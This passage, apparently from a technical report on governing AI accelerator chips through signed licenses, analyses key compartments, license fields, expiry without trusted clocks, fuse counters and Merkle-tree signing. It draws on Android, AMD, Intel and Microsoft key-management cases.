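Seven fuses are enough to choose among 80 keys, but an owner might burn more of them later. Turning 0000101 into 0000111 would switch a chip from key 5 to key 7, which would help a smuggler who has the private half of key 7. To prevent this, the designers could use seven pairs of fuses and have the factory burn exactly one fuse in each pair. Burning the other fuse in a pair would make the pair invalid, and the block would halt. Each block would need its own fuses, because Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrusted. Fourteen fuses per block is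 modest compared with the about 2,000 used in one of Petrie's backup designs.

With this arrangement, a corrupt factory employee could select the wrong key but couldn't add a new one. However, the regulator would have to create all 80 key pairs before the factory made the masks. If the regulator stored the private keys together, one break-in could expose them all, as happened at MSI.

The factory could instead burn each batch's whole public key into fuses, which would allow any number of batches. But an employee could then burn in their own key and write licenses for those chips. Someone could also put the same key in every batch by mistake, and perhaps nobody would notice until a theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes a similar warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that although greater diversity limits the effect of a compromise, it adds complexity that can lead to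 mistakes.

A production test would catch most such errors. After permanently locking the fuses, the factory would send each chip one license signed with its batch's key, which should work, and one signed with another batch's key, which should fail. The test would have to cover every block, because each block stores its own copy of the key.

Putting two kinds of block on each chip would protect against both theft and misconfiguration. Half of the blocks could check a hardwired key shared by the whole product line, while the other half checked a batch key stored in fuses. The chip can't compute properly with half its blocks halted, so its owner would need licenses signed with both keys. A thief with the product line's private key would still need the batch keys, and an employee who burned in a false batch key would still need the product line's private key. This seems the best of these options,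 though the regulator would have to sign twice as many licenses. It also fits Petrie's advice to put several block designs on each chip.

Some of Petrie's backup blocks use secret keys that the chip and the regulator share, instead of public keys. If every block had its own 256-bit secret, the regulator's file for 4,000,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would be about 1.3 terabytes, which would fit on one portable drive. The regulator would need to divide that file by batch too and store the parts separately.

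A batch key stays with a chip for life, so nobody has to change it when the chip is leased or sold. A batch has no natural owner, so the regulator, or the chipmaker on its behalf, would probably hold the private key.

The main weakness of batch keys is that a large order may come from a single production run, so one stolen key might unlock all 10,000 chips in a project. If the factory instead spread each order randomly across 400 compartments, each with its own key, one stolen key would unlock only about 25 of the project's chips. But replacing a stolen key would then affect a few chips in nearly every large data center.

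### Android's batch attestation keys

Android phones once used batch keys for attestation. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google on each device. Every phone in a batch contained the same private key, so a thief could steal it by breaking into any one of them. A license compartment doesn't have this problem, because its chips contain only the public key.

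Google required phones to share attestation keys to protect privacy. If each phone had its own permanent key, apps could use it to track the phone. The Android 9 rules in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* therefore required each key to cover enough phones that it couldn't identify any single phone.

The rules give batches of 100,000 as one way to comply, not as a strict minimum. A manufacturer could use one key for a whole model until it had made 100,000 units, and then a different key for each 100,000. A model with only 30,000 units would have a batch of 30,000.

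Revoking a leaked batch key also affects every honest owner in the batch, but leaving it valid would let people keep using copies of it. A-SIT Plus notes that Google considers how many devices a revocation would affect. Google's public status list can mark a key as suspended instead of permanently revoked. A chip regulator could use a similar status to pause a batch while investigating a suspected theft.

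Remote provisioning removed the need for large batches, because a phone can now have its own permanent identity without showing it to apps. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024) records the deletion of both the sharing rule and the 100,000-unit example. Manufacturers now only have to prevent attestation keys from being used as permanent device identifiers.

The new certificates also show roughly how many certificates Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. A service can treat an unusually high number as a sign of abuse. Since April 10, 2026, phones with remote provisioning have used a new root key, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* A service that trusted only this root could probably reject all the old batch keys at once, but it would also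 reject older phones.

Privacy is a weaker reason for batch attestation keys on AI chips, because the regulator already needs each chip's device ID to write its licenses.

### Customer keys and AMD's keys for cloud providers

If each customer has its own compartment, a thief who steals one license-signing key can unlock only one customer's chips, and the regulator knows which customer to contact. But customers vary in size. If one cloud company owned 1,000,000 of the fleet's 4,000,000 chips, its single key would cover a quarter of the fleet. The regulator could split that company's chips into 100 compartments of 10,000 each and group many small customers into one compartment.

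The regulator could hold the private keys or delegate them to large customers. Delegation would let a customer license its chips without waiting for the regulator, but a dishonest customer could then license chips it had secretly sold. Delegation is therefore safer if the chip also requires the regulator's signature.

AMD already offers a separate attestation key for each cloud provider. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) and a Linux patch by Roth (2024) describe the main steps:

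1. AMD's key server keeps a 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and processor family.
2. The provider contacts the server, which identifies it by the name in its TLS certificate, the kind used for secure web connections.
3. The provider obtains a key derived from its seed and loads it into a processor with a firmware command.
4. The processor signs attestations with that key. AMD's certificate for the key gives the provider's ID but not the chip's.

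*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that some providers don't want customers to be able to identify individual processors. *SoK* (2025) notes that a shared key also lets a provider move customers' work among its machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the chip-specific key on machines reserved for one customer and the provider key on machines that several customers share.

Someone who extracted a provider key from one processor could impersonate that provider's other processors of the same family and firmware version. The key wouldn't work for another provider or family. Someone who stole the provider's TLS credentials could presumably request the provider's key for machines outside its data centers. AMD keeps the seeds for all enrolled providers in one system, so someone who copied them could impersonate every one of those providers.

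As with AMD's chip certificates, the revocation list can't single out one provider's certificate, so a verifier would have to keep its own list of rejected provider IDs.

Customers who only want to know that a processor is genuine get the same assurance from the provider key as from the chip-specific one. But a regulator that relied on the provider key couldn't look for duplicate identities or reject one compromised chip. It would do better to keep chip-specific keys and put the customer's ID in each chip's certificate.

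### Several certificate owners on one device

A leased chip may have to prove its identity to its manufacturer, the data center that owns it and the tenant who uses it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, has drafted a specification that lets all three parties issue certificates for the same chip. Contributors to the draft include engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom.

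Each party has its own root key, and whoever requests an attestation chooses which party's certificate to receive. A thief with the tenant's root key could therefore fool the tenant's verifiers, but not verifiers that trust only the data center's root. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card already has spare slots that can store these certificates.

The data center relies on the manufacturer's certificate only when it first registers a chip, so a later theft of the manufacturer's root key doesn't affect chips that are already registered. After the theft, the data center would need other evidence that new chips are genuine, since the thief could certify fakes. A regulator could protect itself in the same way by certifying each chip at an inspection.

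If a tenant certifies a key that the chip derives from its firmware and its owner's settings, changing the firmware or the settings stops the certificate from working. But the certificate works again if the owner restores the old settings, so this doesn't replace revocation, which the draft doesn't cover.

Licenses need more care than attestations. If a chip accepted a license from any one of three parties, a thief could unlock it with any one of their keys. Requiring signatures from all three would make theft harder, but any one of them could then stop the chip by withholding its signature.

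### Regional keys

A regional key limits the damage from a break-in at one country's licensing office. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licenses for chips exported to countries with a higher risk of theft or re-export, so a regulator might start by giving those countries separate keys.

Regions are too large to be the only division. With five equal regions, each key would cover 800,000 chips in the example fleet. Each regional office could instead keep an offline intermediate key and use it to certify keys for smaller compartments.

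A regional key doesn't show where a chip is, because a chip smuggled into another region still accepts licenses from its original region. The office could require a location report before renewing a license, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, but a thief with the key could issue licenses without requiring a report.

The same paper says that a regulator or a "counterparty" could sign licenses. In an international agreement, the counterparty could be another country. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the license-signing key is the governing authority, and mentions an escrow agent or a group of representatives as possible holders. An importing country that held the key alone could license forbidden uses without stealing a key, while an exporting country with sole control could shut down the importer's chips by refusing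 to renew their licenses.

Requiring both countries' signatures would force a thief to steal two keys, but either country could then stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a deliberate version of this, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing. They expect that blocs would rarely use this power, but that it would give countries behind in AI some leverage in negotiations. They also warn that a bloc designing the license mechanism for another bloc's chips could hide flaws in it and use them to restrict those chips. A country's own regional key wouldn't protect it from such flaws.

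### Moving a chip between compartments

Leasing, selling, repairing or relocating a chip can require a change of compartment, depending on how the regulator drew the boundaries.

| Event | Batch compartments | Customer compartments | Regional compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | No change | No change if the owner obtains the licenses for the tenant | Change if the tenant takes the chip to another region |
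| Resale | No change | Move the chip to the buyer's compartment | Change only if the buyer is in another region |
| Repair | A replacement chip may have a different batch key | Move the replacement into the customer's compartment | Usually no change |
| Relocation by the same owner | No change | No change | Change if the new site is in another region |

Suppose the regulator has one transfer key that signs orders to move any chip between compartments. With separate stored keys, each order contains a new public key, so a thief with the transfer key could put their own public key in every chip. With labeled certificates, each order contains a new compartment number. A thief with the transfer key and any one of the 400 license-signing keys could move all 4,000,000 chips into that license-signing key's compartment and license them there.

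Even without a license-signing key, the thief could disrupt honest owners by moving their chips to compartments for which the owners had no licenses. The theft of a key that can move chips between two compartments therefore puts the chips in both at risk.

The regulator can avoid this by giving each compartment its own transfer key and requiring two signatures. To move a chip from compartment 12 to compartment 31:

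1. The chip supplies its device ID, its current compartment number and a nonce.
2. The office for compartment 12 signs a release that includes those details and the new number.
3. The office for compartment 31 adds its signature.
4. The chip checks both signatures and the nonce, then replaces its compartment number.

A thief with all of compartment 31's keys couldn't take chips from compartment 12 without compartment 12's transfer key. The two offices should keep their transfer keys offline and apart, since a thief who got both could move chips in either direction. A thief with the root key could still reach every compartment by certifying new transfer keys.

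The chip also needs a safe place to store its compartment number. Fuses with room for eight 16-bit numbers would let the chip change compartments seven times after the first assignment. Rewritable memory would allow any number of changes, but an owner might restore an old copy to return the chip to a breached compartment. A counter in fuses could prevent that, though each change would use up some of the fuses.

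The regulator should hold the transfer keys. If customers held them, a bankrupt or uncooperative seller could leave the buyer with chips that nobody could license. Repair shops shouldn't hold them either. Android has a similar problem with the hardware identifiers that phones can attest to. The Android Open Source Project wants repair facilities to be able to restore those identifiers, but requires them to keep users from doing so, since a user could enter a false identity. Instead of giving repair shops the keys, a chip regulator could move faulty chips into a repair compartment, where each license allowed only enough computing for tests.

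### Smugglers and the breached compartment

The main objection to compartments is that smugglers can choose which chips to buy. If a thief offers forged licenses for compartment 217, smugglers will look for chips from that compartment, and the other 399 keys won't stop them. Hiding the compartment numbers wouldn't help for long, because a buyer could test a chip by trying one of the forged licenses on it.

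The trade in leaked Android keys suggests that such a market could develop. A-SIT Plus describes marketplaces for working keys, though community reports suggest Google often revokes a key within days or a couple of weeks once many people use it. A chip regulator would also have a good chance of discovering a key that a thief sold openly, but less chance if the thief used it quietly for a single project.

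Compartments still help, because they limit the supply of useful chips and the regulator knows where to act first. The chipmaker can stop selling chips from compartment 217 and replace the key on the unsold ones. The regulator can then count the chips customers already have and replace the key on those too. If it can re-key 50,000 chips a week, it could finish a compartment of 10,000 in less than two days. Re-keying the whole fleet would take 80 weeks, and smugglers could buy chips throughout that time.

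Replacing the key can't recover chips that smugglers already have, since the smugglers would refuse the new key, and it can't repair chips whose only key is in the mask. Withholding licenses from a diverted batch would normally make it useless, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues, but forged licenses would keep the chips running.

How well the response works also depends on who owns the compartment's chips. If one company owns them all, inspectors can check its data centers and stop it from selling the chips. If the factory has scattered them among hundreds of owners, any of those owners might sell to a smuggler. But scattering protects better against a project that already has a large cluster, because one stolen key would unlock only a few of the project's chips.

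A large customer could have both protections. The regulator could randomly divide the customer's 1,000,000 chips among 100 compartments used only for that customer. One stolen key would then unlock only about 100 chips in a stolen cluster of 10,000. After a key theft, inspectors would still have only one company to visit.

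## Licenses with narrow scope and short life

Compartments limit how many chips a stolen license-signing key can unlock. The contents of each license and the expiry date of its signing key can limit what those chips may do and for how long.

### What each field in a license prevents

Petrie's 2024 license contains a device ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles. A regulator could add the permitted use and, as Petrie and Aarne propose, the oldest firmware version that the license works with. It could also replace the license ID with a nonce from the chip.

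| Field | What a cheating owner could do without it | What it takes from a thief with the license-signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | Run thousands of chips on one license | Little. The thief must sign a license for each chip |
| License ID | Use the same license again and again | Little. The thief picks a higher number |
| Nonce | Reuse licenses, or save them for later | The ability to prepare forgeries in advance |
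| Compute allowance | Run forever on one license | Nothing, unless something else caps the allowance |
| Minimum firmware version | Stay on old firmware that has a known flaw | Nothing. The thief writes the lowest version |
| Permitted use | Get a license for one purpose and use it for another | Nothing, unless something else restricts the use |

Since the thief fills in these fields in a forged license, a limit works only if it is set somewhere the thief can't change, such as the chip's circuits or the certificate that the root key signed. If the certificate caps each license at 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, the chip will reject a forged license that allows more.

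A license could limit the kind of work a chip does. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could meter, including the data it exchanges with other chips. Chips exchange a lot of data when many of them train a model together, so a license that allowed plenty of arithmetic but little data exchange would let a chip do small jobs but not join a large training run. If the certificate for a compartment of small customers set the same limit, someone who stole that compartment's key couldn't use it to build a training cluster.

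Nonces also make a stolen key harder to exploit, because each renewal needs a new signature from someone who still has the key. This gives investigators more chances to find that person. With license IDs, a thief could sign five years of licenses for a chip in one afternoon and then destroy the key.

The compute allowance determines how long a license lasts. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example license would last just under a week:

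10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 86,400) ≈ 6.8 days

This is 6.8 days of running time, and the license lasts longer on a chip with a slower clock. In the 2024 design, a chip loses the unused part of its license when it loses power, so owners need spare licenses for restarts.

### Intel On Demand

Through its On Demand program, Intel has already sold licenses that activate accelerators built into some Xeon server processors, either permanently or based on use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the owner first wrote a key certificate into the processor's memory, and the processor used it to authenticate each license. Intel (2022) also describes a 32-bit meter that only counts up and measures how long the processor has been powered on. It normally counts in seconds, so it can count up to 136 years.

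The program appears to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the program's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the related documents from its website. TechSpot also concluded that Intel had no plans to develop the program further, but neither outlet cites an announcement from Intel. Customers who paid for permanent activation probably still have their features.

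On Demand showed that a chipmaker can put license checks in ordinary server processors. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept them, since many objected to paying again for hardware they had already bought. A governance license would also be more restrictive, because an AI chip would stop working without one, whereas an unlicensed Xeon lacked only the extra features.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

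A license and the key that signs it have separate lifetimes. Suppose a regulator delegates signing to a key whose certificate lasts 90 days, and each license lasts seven. A thief copies the key when its certificate has 30 days left. The thief can forge licenses for those 30 days, and a chip that starts using one on the last day can run for seven more:

exposure = *R* + *L* = 30 + 7 = 37 days

Here *L* is the life of a license, and *R* is the time until the certificate expires or the regulator discovers the theft and gets a revocation to the chip, whichever comes first.

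Stockpiling licenses can make the exposure much longer. Suppose the chip can store *n* licenses and checks the certificate only when its owner loads one. The last forged license then runs out after *R* + *nL* days, which is 30 + 52 × 7 = 394 days with 52 stored licenses. The chip should therefore check the certificate again when it starts using each license, which brings the exposure back to 37 days.

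In Petrie's 2025 design, each license adds to a security block's allowance, so someone who stole the signing key could stockpile a year's worth of allowance in one day by signing a series of nonces. Capping the allowance at one license's worth would prevent this. Even without a cap, the chip's owner would lose the stockpile in a power cut, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip turns on.

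Owners can also stockpile genuine licenses, which would delay a regulator trying to stop a dangerous project. But licenses can't expire too quickly. Petrie recommends that they last for days, so that owners have time to restore communication if a network fails.

Shortening the certificate usually helps more than shortening the license. With 90-day certificates and seven-day licenses, the worst case is 97 days. Cutting licenses to one day reduces that only to 91 days, and the example fleet of 4,000,000 chips would need 4,000,000 signatures a day instead of about 570,000. Cutting certificates to 30 days, with seven-day licenses, reduces the worst case to 37 days. The root key would then sign about 4,900 certificates a year for the 400 compartments, up from about 1,600.

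Expiry helps only if the thief can't also steal the replacement key. An intruder who is still inside the licensing office when staff create that key may be able to steal it.

### Expiry on a chip without a clock

These calculations assume that the chip can check whether a certificate has expired, which an offline chip usually can't do. It could get the date from the computer it is plugged into, but a smuggler who owns that computer can set its clock back. The stolen key would then keep working for the rest of the chip's life.

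A nonce proves that a license is new, but not that its signer still has authority. Suppose a key's certificate expired in March, and a thief is still using the key in December. When the chip generates a nonce, the thief can sign a new license that includes it. To prove that the signer still has authority, someone with a different key would have to sign something current.

| Method | What the chip needs | How a smuggler might get around it |
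|---|---|---|
| Secure clock | A protected clock, usually with a battery | Slow the clock or drain the battery |
| Signed time | A dated message for each new license | Obtain the time-signing key as well |
| Period numbers | A counter in fuses | Never load a newer certificate |

O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a secure clock to make licenses expire and prevent stockpiling. A battery inside a protective enclosure would keep the clock running during shipping and storage. An attacker might slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. If the clock ran at half speed, a certificate with 30 days left would last 60. A chip whose battery had died would also have to reject licenses until it received the date from a trusted source. Otherwise, smugglers could drain the battery to get around the expiry date.

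A clock that counted only running time, like Intel's meter, wouldn't need a battery. The factory would store the date in the chip, and the chip would add its running time to that date. The clock would fall behind the real date whenever the chip was off, but the lag would grow slowly for a smuggler who ran the chip day and night. The chip would have to save the count regularly. If it did so once an hour, an owner could freeze the clock by cutting the power every 59 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that round up at each start, which would prevent this.

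With signed time, the chip sends a nonce to a time server, which signs the nonce together with the current date. The chip uses that date to check the certificate. A smuggler might request the date today and give the reply to the chip next year, so the chip should discard each nonce after a day. The chip must also refuse to run without a recent date, which means every renewal needs an exchange of messages, even if someone carries them by hand.

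The time-signing key would be another governance key, but a thief couldn't license a chip with it alone. The time server could also refuse to give the date to chips reported as smuggled. It would then be a second licensing authority, and a thief would need both the licensing key and the time-signing key to run those chips.

### Period numbers and fuse counters

The cheapest substitute for a clock is for the regulator to number the certificates by month. The chip's fuses record the lowest number it will accept. When the chip receives a certificate for month 38, it burns a fuse and then rejects the key for month 37. This protects honest owners from anyone using an old key to interfere with their chips. But a smuggler who had the key for month 37 would never load a certificate for month 38, so the old key would work indefinitely.

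The regulator could close this gap by limiting the number of licenses in each period. For example, the certificate for month 37 might cover only license IDs 361 to 370. The chip already rejects any ID that isn't higher than the last one it used, so a thief with that month's key could forge at most ten licenses for each chip. At 6.8 days each, they would provide 68 days of use. A chip that runs constantly needs about five licenses a month, and the other five would be spares for restarts.

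This would also stop a thief from using an enormous license ID to disable a chip. The stolen key could only sign IDs up to 370, and the next month's licenses would start at 371. The factory would have to set the counter on each new chip to the current month, or a chip made years later would accept the stolen key.

The main constraint is the number of fuses, because a simple counter uses one for each step and eventually runs out. Petrie guesses that existing chips might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Caliptra has a 128-bit counter for its own firmware version and another for the signed list of firmware that the rest of the chip may run. CHIPS Alliance is removing an older 32-bit counter.

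| Counter | Lasts, with weekly steps | Lasts, with monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, the low end of Petrie's 2024 guess | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 32 bits, Caliptra's older counter | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 100 bits, also within Petrie's guess | 1.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 128 bits, each of Caliptra's current counters | 2.5 years | 10.7 years |
| 2,000 bits, in one of Petrie's 2025 backup designs | 38 years | 167 years |

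Caliptra uses its counters for firmware versions, so a chipmaker would have to add another for periods. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators stay in use for about three years, so the counter would need 36 steps for monthly periods or 157 for weekly ones. A 128-bit counter would be enough only for monthly periods. Ten license IDs a month would use 360 fuses in three years.

For chips with few spare fuses, Petrie suggests making each license last longer. If the chip burns one fuse per license, 100 fuses would last three years with 11-day licenses. With only 10 fuses, each license would have to last about 110 days to cover the same period, and a forged license could last as long. For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie suggests nonces, which would not solve the problem of the expired signer.

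### Signing quotas

A regulator can also limit how many licenses a key signs. A compartment of 10,000 chips that each use a license every 6.8 days needs about 1,500 licenses a day. The licensing office could program its HSM to stop signing after 2,000 licenses in a day.

An intruder who took over the computers that send requests to the HSM could then get about 500 forged licenses a day. Forging more would use up signatures that honest owners needed, and those owners would complain. Without a quota, an HSM that signs 1,000 licenses a second could produce a three-year supply for the whole compartment in less than half an hour.

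The quota has no effect on a thief who copies the key and signs on another computer, because only the HSM counts signatures. The chips can't enforce the quota either, because a license doesn't contain a count of the others the key has signed, and an offline chip can't count the licenses that other chips receive. A chip can limit only itself, for example to ten license IDs a month.

### How Microsoft's key limits failed

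Microsoft had intended to limit the scope and life of the signing key that hackers used in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why neither limit worked.

Microsoft had automated the replacement of signing keys for business accounts, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand. They stopped doing so in 2021, and the company had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The stolen key was still valid 26 months after its planned retirement.

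The limit on scope failed because Microsoft listed its consumer and business public keys together without adequately updating the code that it and its partners used to tell them apart. Microsoft made the change because customers had asked for a single place to look up the keys.

The hackers, a group linked to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, were reading email by May 15. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone and also entered the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. Microsoft first suspected stolen credentials and took ten days to work out that the hackers were forging tokens.

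Invalidating the key helped the investigation because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with it, so any new token that used it had to be a forgery. A chip regulator could similarly retire a key, wait for the last genuine licenses to expire, and then look for chips whose attestations show they are still using licenses signed with that key.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but didn't correct this publicly until March 2024, when it still didn't know the cause. A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure that the replacement key is safe.

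The board concluded that automatic key replacement, or an alert for old keys, would have made the 2016 key invalid by 2023. Other cloud companies had stronger protections. Google records many of its login tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. It also replaces keys automatically where possible. Amazon gives each customer separate keys and derives narrower signing keys from them. A database of genuine licenses would help with chips that connect to the regulator, but an offline chip couldn't consult it.

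The board also recommends including proprietary data in tokens to make forgeries easier to detect. A regulator could put a code in each license, computed with a secret kept apart from the license-signing key, so that a thief who stole only the signing key couldn't produce the right code. Offline chips wouldn't check the code, but an inspector who copied a license from a suspicious chip could.

### Shorter certificates on the web

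Microsoft's experience suggests that short key lives are hard to maintain when people have to replace the keys by hand. The web is moving to certificates with much shorter lives, which automation makes practical. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and certificate issuers, voted to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027.

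Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, already offers some that last a little over six days. The forum's rules let issuers leave revocation information out of such certificates because they expire so soon.

An administrator can renew a 398-day certificate by hand about once a year. A 47-day certificate needs at least eight renewals a year, and a six-day one needs more than 50. Websites that use such short-lived certificates rely on software to request and install each replacement.

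A governed chip can't rely on its owner's clock to check whether a certificate has expired, because the owner may be a smuggler who wants the chip to accept an expired one. Browsers can use the clock on the visitor's computer for this check because the visitor wants to avoid fake websites.

Software could handle most license renewals. Replacing the license-signing keys is harder to automate, because staff must take the offline root key out of storage to certify each new key. They could certify the next 12 monthly keys in one session, but if they kept all 12 private keys in the same HSM, a thief might steal a year's worth at once.

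## Issuing licenses to millions of chips

If each of the example fleet's 4,000,000 accelerators needs one license a week, the regulator must make about 6.6 signatures a second:

4,000,000 ÷ (7 × 86,400) ≈ 6.6

The load is much heavier in Petrie's 2025 design, where every security block on a chip generates its own nonce and needs its own license. To calculate the chance of a nonce repeating, Petrie assumes 1,000,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses a day per block. That comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

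Commercial HSMs can sign that quickly. Entrust's *Hardware Security Modules* lists models that make 2,070, 7,530 and 23,890 signatures a second with 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, under lab conditions. Thales lists 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 for its own models.

| Fleet and licenses | Signatures per second | HSMs needed at 20,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 chips, one license a week | 6.6 | 1 |
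| 1,000,000 chips with 1,000 blocks, two licenses a day per block | 23,000 | 2 |
| 4,000,000 chips, same arrangement | 93,000 | 5 |
| 4,000,000 chips with 10,000 blocks, two licenses a day per block | 930,000 | 47 |

These are averages, and the peaks could be much higher. Security blocks lose their allowances when the power fails, so an outage at a data center with 100,000 chips would create an immediate need for 100 million licenses. One HSM making 20,000 signatures a second would take 83 minutes to sign them.

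O'Gara and colleagues list large-scale deployment as an open problem for licensing. Moving the messages may be harder than signing them quickly. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kB of nonces for each renewal, so 100,000 chips would send about 1 GB of random-looking data out of the building. The owner of an isolated data center might worry that someone had hidden secrets in it.

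Issuing licenses on demand also keeps the signing key online. Requests arrive day and night, so the HSM needs a constant connection to the computers that receive them. That gives an intruder far more chances to misuse or steal the key than if the HSM were kept in a safe all week.

### Delegated issuers

One way to handle the load is to give each compartment its own issuer, with an online key that only that compartment's chips accept. The issuer starts with a list of permitted chips and a certificate from the root key. For each request, it:

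1. checks that the device ID is on the list and that the chip is due for a license;
2. has its HSM sign a license containing the ID and the chip's nonce or next license number;
3. returns the license with the issuer's certificate.

With 10,000 chips in a compartment, an issuer would sign about one license a minute. Even if every chip had 1,000 blocks that each needed two licenses a day, the issuer would make 230 signatures a second, well below the maximum rate of the slowest HSMs above.

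All 400 keys are online, so a shared flaw could expose them together. Each owner also depends on a single issuer, because their chips reject licenses from the others. If an issuer lost its key and had no backup, the regulator would have to certify a new key before the chips' current licenses ran out.

### One signature for a week of licenses

If its licenses use numbers instead of nonces, the regulator can prepare a week's licenses for every chip in advance, without waiting for requests. A fast HSM could sign all 4,000,000 in 200 seconds and stay disconnected for the rest of the week.

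A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces the 4,000,000 signatures to one. The regulator starts with a list of permitted chips and their next license numbers, and follows these steps:

1. An online computer writes the licenses and hashes each one.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root hash.
3. Staff carry the root hash, which is only 32 bytes, to the offline HSM and sign it.
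4. The online computer sends each owner the licenses, the signature, and the hashes that each chip needs to connect its license to the root hash.

A tree with 22 levels has room for 2<sup>22</sup>, or 4,194,304, licenses. Each chip therefore needs 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes in total. It combines them with its license like this:

```
h[0]  = H(license)
h[1]  = H(h[0] || s[1])
h[2]  = H(h[1] || s[2])
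...
h[22] = H(h[21] || s[22])
```

Here s[1] to s[22] are the hashes that came with the license. The license's position in the tree determines which of the two values goes first at each step. The chip accepts the license if the signature is valid for h[22]. Changing the license would change h[22], and nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that would restore the signed value.

Signing only once leaves time for people to supervise the process. Several organizations could each approve the signature, which would be impractical for millions of separate licenses. The tree could also include spare licenses for restarts. Ten licenses per chip for a month would make 40,000,000, and each would need 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

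The weak point is the computer that builds the tree. Staff at the offline HSM see only a root hash, and they can't tell from it which licenses the tree contains. An intruder on that computer could add licenses for thousands of smuggled chips, and the staff would sign the root hash without noticing. To prevent this, the staff could bring the full list of licenses to a second offline computer, compare it with the permitted chips, and rebuild the tree. At 100 bytes per license, the list would take up 400 MB.

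A thief who stole the offline key could sign a tree of forged licenses for the whole fleet. The regulator could limit the damage by using a separate tree and key for each compartment. With 10,000 licenses in a tree, the proof for each license needs only 14 hashes, but staff would have to make 400 signatures a week.

### Merkle tree certificates on the web

Web browsers are beginning to use the same method, mainly because signatures that can resist quantum computers are large. One common type is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a current elliptic-curve signature. Google (2026) announced in February that it was working with partners on certificates based on Merkle trees for Chrome, and that it had no immediate plan to add conventional certificates with the new signatures to Chrome's list of trusted roots.

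In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an issuer adds every certificate to a public log and signs a hash tree of the log, perhaps every two seconds. Browsers can also download certain root hashes in the background and then check certificates under those hashes without a signature. In one example, an issuer adds 4,400,000 certificates an hour, so each needs 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. That is one more hash than the chip fleet needs, because 4,400,000 is slightly more than 2<sup>22</sup>.

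Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic, tried the method with Chrome on 1,000 real websites, using certificates that lasted seven days. Valenta reports in *MTC experiment early results* that the typical connection was about 9% faster and that few browsers lacked up-to-date root hashes. The design isn't final; the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08 of the draft, dated November 1, 2026, as a working-group document.

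Benjamin and colleagues note that signing less often could let issuers store their keys more securely. A web issuer can't wait a week between signatures, because a new website may need a certificate immediately. A chip regulator could sign less often, because it knows most of its chips in advance.

The web design also addresses the problem of hidden entries. Browsers can require signatures from independent organizations called cosigners. Some cosigners only check that the issuer hasn't altered old entries, while others, called mirrors, publish a full copy of the log. If chips required a mirror's signature, a thief with the regulator's key would have to either steal the mirror's key too or submit the forged licenses to the mirror, where anyone could find them. The mirror would reveal how many chips each owner was licensing unless the regulator disguised the device IDs.

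A weekly signature doesn't suit licenses that must include a fresh nonce, because the regulator can't put a nonce in the tree before the chip generates it. A chip that restarted with new nonces might sit idle for days until the next signing. Signing a small tree every few seconds would avoid the wait, but the key would have to be online again.

Even then, a chip could reduce the load by combining the nonces from its 1,000 blocks into one tree, so that a single signature would cover them all. Licensing 1,000,000 chips twice a day would then take 23 signatures a second instead of 23,000. Each block would receive ten hashes and need the circuitry to check them.

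### Broadcast encryption

Broadcast encryption replaces individual licenses with one message that unlocks every chip except those on an exclusion list. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presents two versions for devices that may never go online, such as DVD players. Both arrange the devices at the bottom of a branching tree.

In the first version, called complete subtree, every point in the tree has its own random secret key. At the factory, each chip receives the keys on the path from its own position to the top. To license the fleet for a week, the regulator would:

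1. choose a random unlocking key;
2. find the largest branches that contain no excluded chips;
3. encrypt the unlocking key once for each of those branches, using the branch's secret key;
4. publish the results as one message.

With eight chips, excluding chip 3 would leave three branches: chips 1 and 2, chip 4, and chips 5 to 8. Chip 3 has none of those branches' keys, so it can't recover the unlocking key. Each of the other chips can decrypt one of the three ciphertexts.

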